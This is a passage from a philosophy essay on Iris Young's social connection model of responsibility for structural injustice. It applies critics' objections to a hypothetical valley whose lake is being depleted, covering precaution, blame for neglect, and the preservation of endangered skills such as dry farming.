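Privileged people benefit from the harmful process and can usually change their habits without much hardship. A household with a full grain store could cut its water use more easily than one struggling to feed six children.

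Young also counts an interest in change as a reason to act. Garment workers have the strongest interest in better factories, and they know things about the work that outsiders don't. In year 20, a 25-year-old couple has more at stake in the lake than an 80-year-old man, although he may remember how to plough without it.

Collective ability means that people already belong to a group that can act, such as a union, church or university, so they needn't start by finding members. In 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. A village school in the valley could likewise add dry farming to its lessons much more easily than parents could organise classes from scratch.

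These considerations can point to different people. The grandmother who knows when to plough has more power than anyone to save the skill, but she may be poor, tired and unlikely to live until the lake fails, so it would be unreasonable to leave the job to her. Other people should bring pupils to her, and perhaps do her share of the heavy work.

### What counts as taking part

Young never defined exactly what counts as contributing to an unjust process. Moellendorf (2021), in *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology*, applies several definitions to the financial crisis that began with American mortgages in 2007. The crisis spread as foreign investment, demand for exports and the money migrants sent home fell. The World Bank expected it to leave 64 million more people living on less than $1.25 a day by the end of 2010.

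Moellendorf's best version counts everyone who responds to the rules as a contributor, except people who are trying to change them. A definition limited to people who follow the rules would leave out Americans who stopped paying their mortgages, although their defaults helped cause the crisis. Without the exception, sweatshop workers who go on strike would count as contributing to the injustice they are fighting.

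Oddly, under this version, a household that campaigns for a water quota would stop being a contributor and so seem to lose the duty it was carrying out. But it presumably still draws water, and people can contribute to a process while resisting it.

Responsibility is harder to assign to the families that gave up dry farming, because they mostly stopped doing something. But each family that stopped gave its neighbours more reason to stop too, so it seems fair to count each one as a contributor to the harm.

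Perhaps taking part doesn't matter as much as Young thought. Gunnemyr argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020) that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty. He borrows an example from the political theorist Maeve McKeown, the debt bondage of teenage girls in Thai brothels. If a group of people who had never contributed to this trade could greatly reduce it with little sacrifice, surely they should. People who campaign against the rhino horn trade also seem to have good reason to, although they have never bought any horn.

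McKeown suggests a broader connection, since nearly everybody takes part in the global economy, as do the brothels. Gunnemyr replies that buying bread at a supermarket is a strange reason to have a duty to girls in a brothel. The broader connection also leaves out people who could help a society cut off from world trade.

Young could answer that outsiders have a general duty to help other human beings, while people who take part in a process together have a more demanding duty to give one another fair terms. But Gunnemyr also finds a tension within Young's model. Its four considerations all largely concern what people are able to do. If ability matters so much in deciding *what* contributors should do, it is hard to see why it is irrelevant to *who* has a duty.

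Gunnemyr seems right about this. A travelling engineer who could see that the lake was about to turn salty should warn the households, even if she had never drunk from it. He thinks contributors usually have duties for more basic reasons: they help cause the injustice, are to blame for it, benefit from it, can do something about it, or have ties to its victims. These reasons explain why we would expect more of an engineer who had lived by the lake for 20 years.

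Moellendorf gives special attention to people who benefit from a harm. Someone who innocently buys a stolen painting should still give it back. Similarly, people who made money from the financial crisis might have to pay more tax and support new rules, whether or not they caused it. This reasoning works well when some people gain from others' losses, but badly for a ruined valley, where those who benefited most are dead and everyone else has lost the lake too.

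### Duties of victims

Young's model also gives duties to victims, and critics say this comes close to blaming them. Gunnemyr points out that some garment workers would lose their jobs or suffer harassment if they joined a union, and that girls locked in a brothel can do almost nothing. A single parent with several badly paid jobs may have no time to reform the clothing trade, and even comfortable people can't work on every injustice they contribute to.

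Young replied that people have a lot of discretion over how to meet these responsibilities. She also thought that reformers who ignore the victims may do more damage. Gunnemyr accepts that victims can sometimes achieve a lot, and notes that a union campaign helped improve conditions in Cambodian garment factories from terrible to very bad. But some people will never get a reasonable chance to act.

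He therefore makes two changes. People without a reasonable opportunity have an excuse, and everyone else has a duty that more important duties can outweigh. A worker who could safely join a union might still be right not to if joining would leave her children hungry.

Moellendorf has a different objection. He doubts that victims who won't fight their own oppression out of self-interest will do so because they are told it is their duty. But duty might help at the lake, where every household has a strong interest in a quota but would do even better if the others went to the meetings and made the cuts. A sense of duty might persuade people to do their part instead of waiting for their neighbours.

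Later generations can have duties too, like the daughter who inherits her parents' household in year 20. A child born in year 41 can't have a duty to save a lake that is already beyond saving, but she may later have a duty to try any seed that turns up.

### Neglecting a duty for 20 years

Young wanted people to accept responsibility without feeling accused, because people who feel accused tend to look for somebody else to blame. She said we could criticise those who do too little, but she didn't want to blame them for the injustice itself.

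In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to the idea that people shouldn't be blamed for failing to meet this kind of responsibility. If a person ignores a duty today, then tomorrow she has failed in it, and it is hard to see why we shouldn't blame her. Otherwise she could ignore it for the rest of her life and only ever be told to do better in future.

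Nussbaum seems right, and Young's model can accommodate the correction. Gunnemyr compares responsibility in Young's model to a chief executive's duty to deal with her company's debts, even if they began before she arrived. She isn't to blame for the debts themselves, but she would be for doing nothing about them. A household that missed every meeting about the lake for 20 years would be to blame for its neglect, which is different from being to blame for the whole ruin.

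*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model can also play down blame that people already deserve. For example, it argues that the American electorate voted to continue the war in Iraq by re-electing George W. Bush in 2004. Young kept the liability model alongside her own, so she could accept that some contributors are also culpable. But culpable people may still find it much more comfortable to talk about the future than about what they did.

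### Teachers, shopkeepers and governments

Many critics complain that the model is too vague. Someone told to "join with others" to reform the global economy may have no idea what specific steps to take.

The philosopher Robin Zheng answered in 2018 that people should start with their social roles. Social structures exist partly because parents, teachers, employers and citizens do what others expect of them, so people can change those structures by performing their roles differently. A teacher in the valley could teach dry farming for an hour a week, a shopkeeper could stock the seed, and a parent could let the children miss a day at the lake to help sow.

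This is much more practical, but ordinary expectations may be part of the problem. Parents in the valley thought that good parents taught useful skills, and dry farming no longer looked useful. Zheng can reply that people don't have to accept the usual idea of a role and should push against its limits. Even then, some jobs belong to no one's role, so unless the valley creates a post like Thompson's overseer, everyone could be an excellent parent, teacher or shopkeeper while nobody measured the lake.

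McKeown thinks Young asks too much of ordinary people and too little of the powerful. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. The injustice is pure if nobody intends it and no agent can end it, avoidable if powerful agents could end it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going because they gain from it.

The original lake is close to a pure case of systemic harm, since no household can save it alone. If a council could impose a quota but never does, the ruin becomes avoidable. If the estate's owner blocks the quota to protect his profits, the ruin becomes deliberate, although he may sincerely hope that his neighbours will manage. That hope distinguishes him from a besieger, but it counts for less the more clearly he can see that they won't.

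McKeown thinks powerful agents can be morally to blame in the avoidable and deliberate cases, while ordinary people have a political responsibility to put pressure on them. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown argues that this responsibility means taking part in global civil society, for example through cross-border campaigns and movements.

Competition may limit what powerful agents can change on their own. A clothing company that pays much more for its shirts could lose customers to one that doesn't. But it can support a law that binds its competitors too, and if it lobbies against such a law, competition is a weak excuse for continuing to pay less. In a pure case there is no powerful agent to pressure, so people have to create one, as the households would if they set up a council.

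### Before anyone is harmed

Young's definition of structural injustice includes the *threat* of deprivation, so the duty can begin in year 10, even though nobody in the valley has run short of water yet. Waiting for an irreversible harm to occur would make little sense, because it would then be too late to change anything.

Waiting reduces the margin for bad luck, but it doesn't increase the cut in water use that people have to make. A one-fifth reduction would stop the lake falling in year 38 just as it would in year 20. Suppose the households make that cut and then a drought halves the inflow to 400 units a year. In year 20 the lake has 4,000 units to spare, enough for ten years of drought, but in year 38 it has only 400, so a single year would turn it salty.

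The households may also not know where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 6,000 to 10,000 units below the starting level. They are safe for 30 years. Each year after that adds five percentage points to the chance that they have already ruined the lake, so if they agree on a quota in year 34, they have already taken a 20% risk.

People have reason to look for thresholds before there is any sign of trouble. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that modern technology had made it a duty to try to foresee distant consequences. He thought that when the stakes were high enough, people should give more weight to the gloomier forecast. That is sensible advice for deciding whether to drain the last of a lake, but it can't settle every case, because refusing to act may also lead to disaster.

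Van de Poel and Sand discuss risks that nobody can know about until they occur, and note that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control. A duty to watch can therefore require only a reasonable effort. If the warden measures the lake carefully and an unknown layer of salt dissolves into it, she has still met that duty.

Preserving an alternative helps even if nobody finds the threshold. Suppose all thousand households have equal incomes, and five keep dry farming even though it costs them half their income. The other 995 could cover the loss by each paying about 0.25% of their income. If each of the five independently has a 10% chance of losing the skill in a generation, the chance that all five lose it is 1 in 100,000. They should probably live in different parts of the valley, since an epidemic or a landslide could otherwise kill all of them.

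People already do this with seeds. When the Syrian civil war forced scientists to leave a seed bank near Aleppo, they had duplicates of its seeds in a vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. In 2015 they began withdrawing the duplicates to grow new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco.

Skills need to be practiced as well as recorded. Carpenters at Ise in Japan have rebuilt its main Shinto shrine about every 20 years since the seventh century, apart from a break of more than 100 years during a period of civil war. Each rebuilding lets younger carpenters learn from people who worked on the last one. Similarly, a book about dry farming would be much more useful to the valley if someone had recently tried its methods.

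Nobody has to keep every alternative going. A society that has abolished slavery needs to remember it, but doesn't need to keep practicing it on a small scale. People will disagree about which ways of life are worth preserving, and the majority will often be poor judges of what they might need later. Paying five families to farm differently is easier to justify than making their children carry on, because the children may want to leave. If they do, people in the valley would have to find other volunteers.

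Memetic lock-in makes early action especially important. Once people can't take an alternative seriously, they have no reasonable opportunity to revive it, so Gunnemyr's excuse would apply to nearly all of them. The duty therefore falls mainly on earlier generations, who can still teach their children the case for a way of life they don't follow themselves.

Outsiders might still be able to help, which is another reason not to limit duties to people who contribute to the harm. But an outsider who is sure that a population needs different ideas may impose his own. Gunnemyr imagines researchers who want to help an isolated island. They first consult the people harmed by its customs and try to respect the islanders' right to govern themselves. A visitor to the valley could similarly plant a field without using lake water and let anyone curious come and look.
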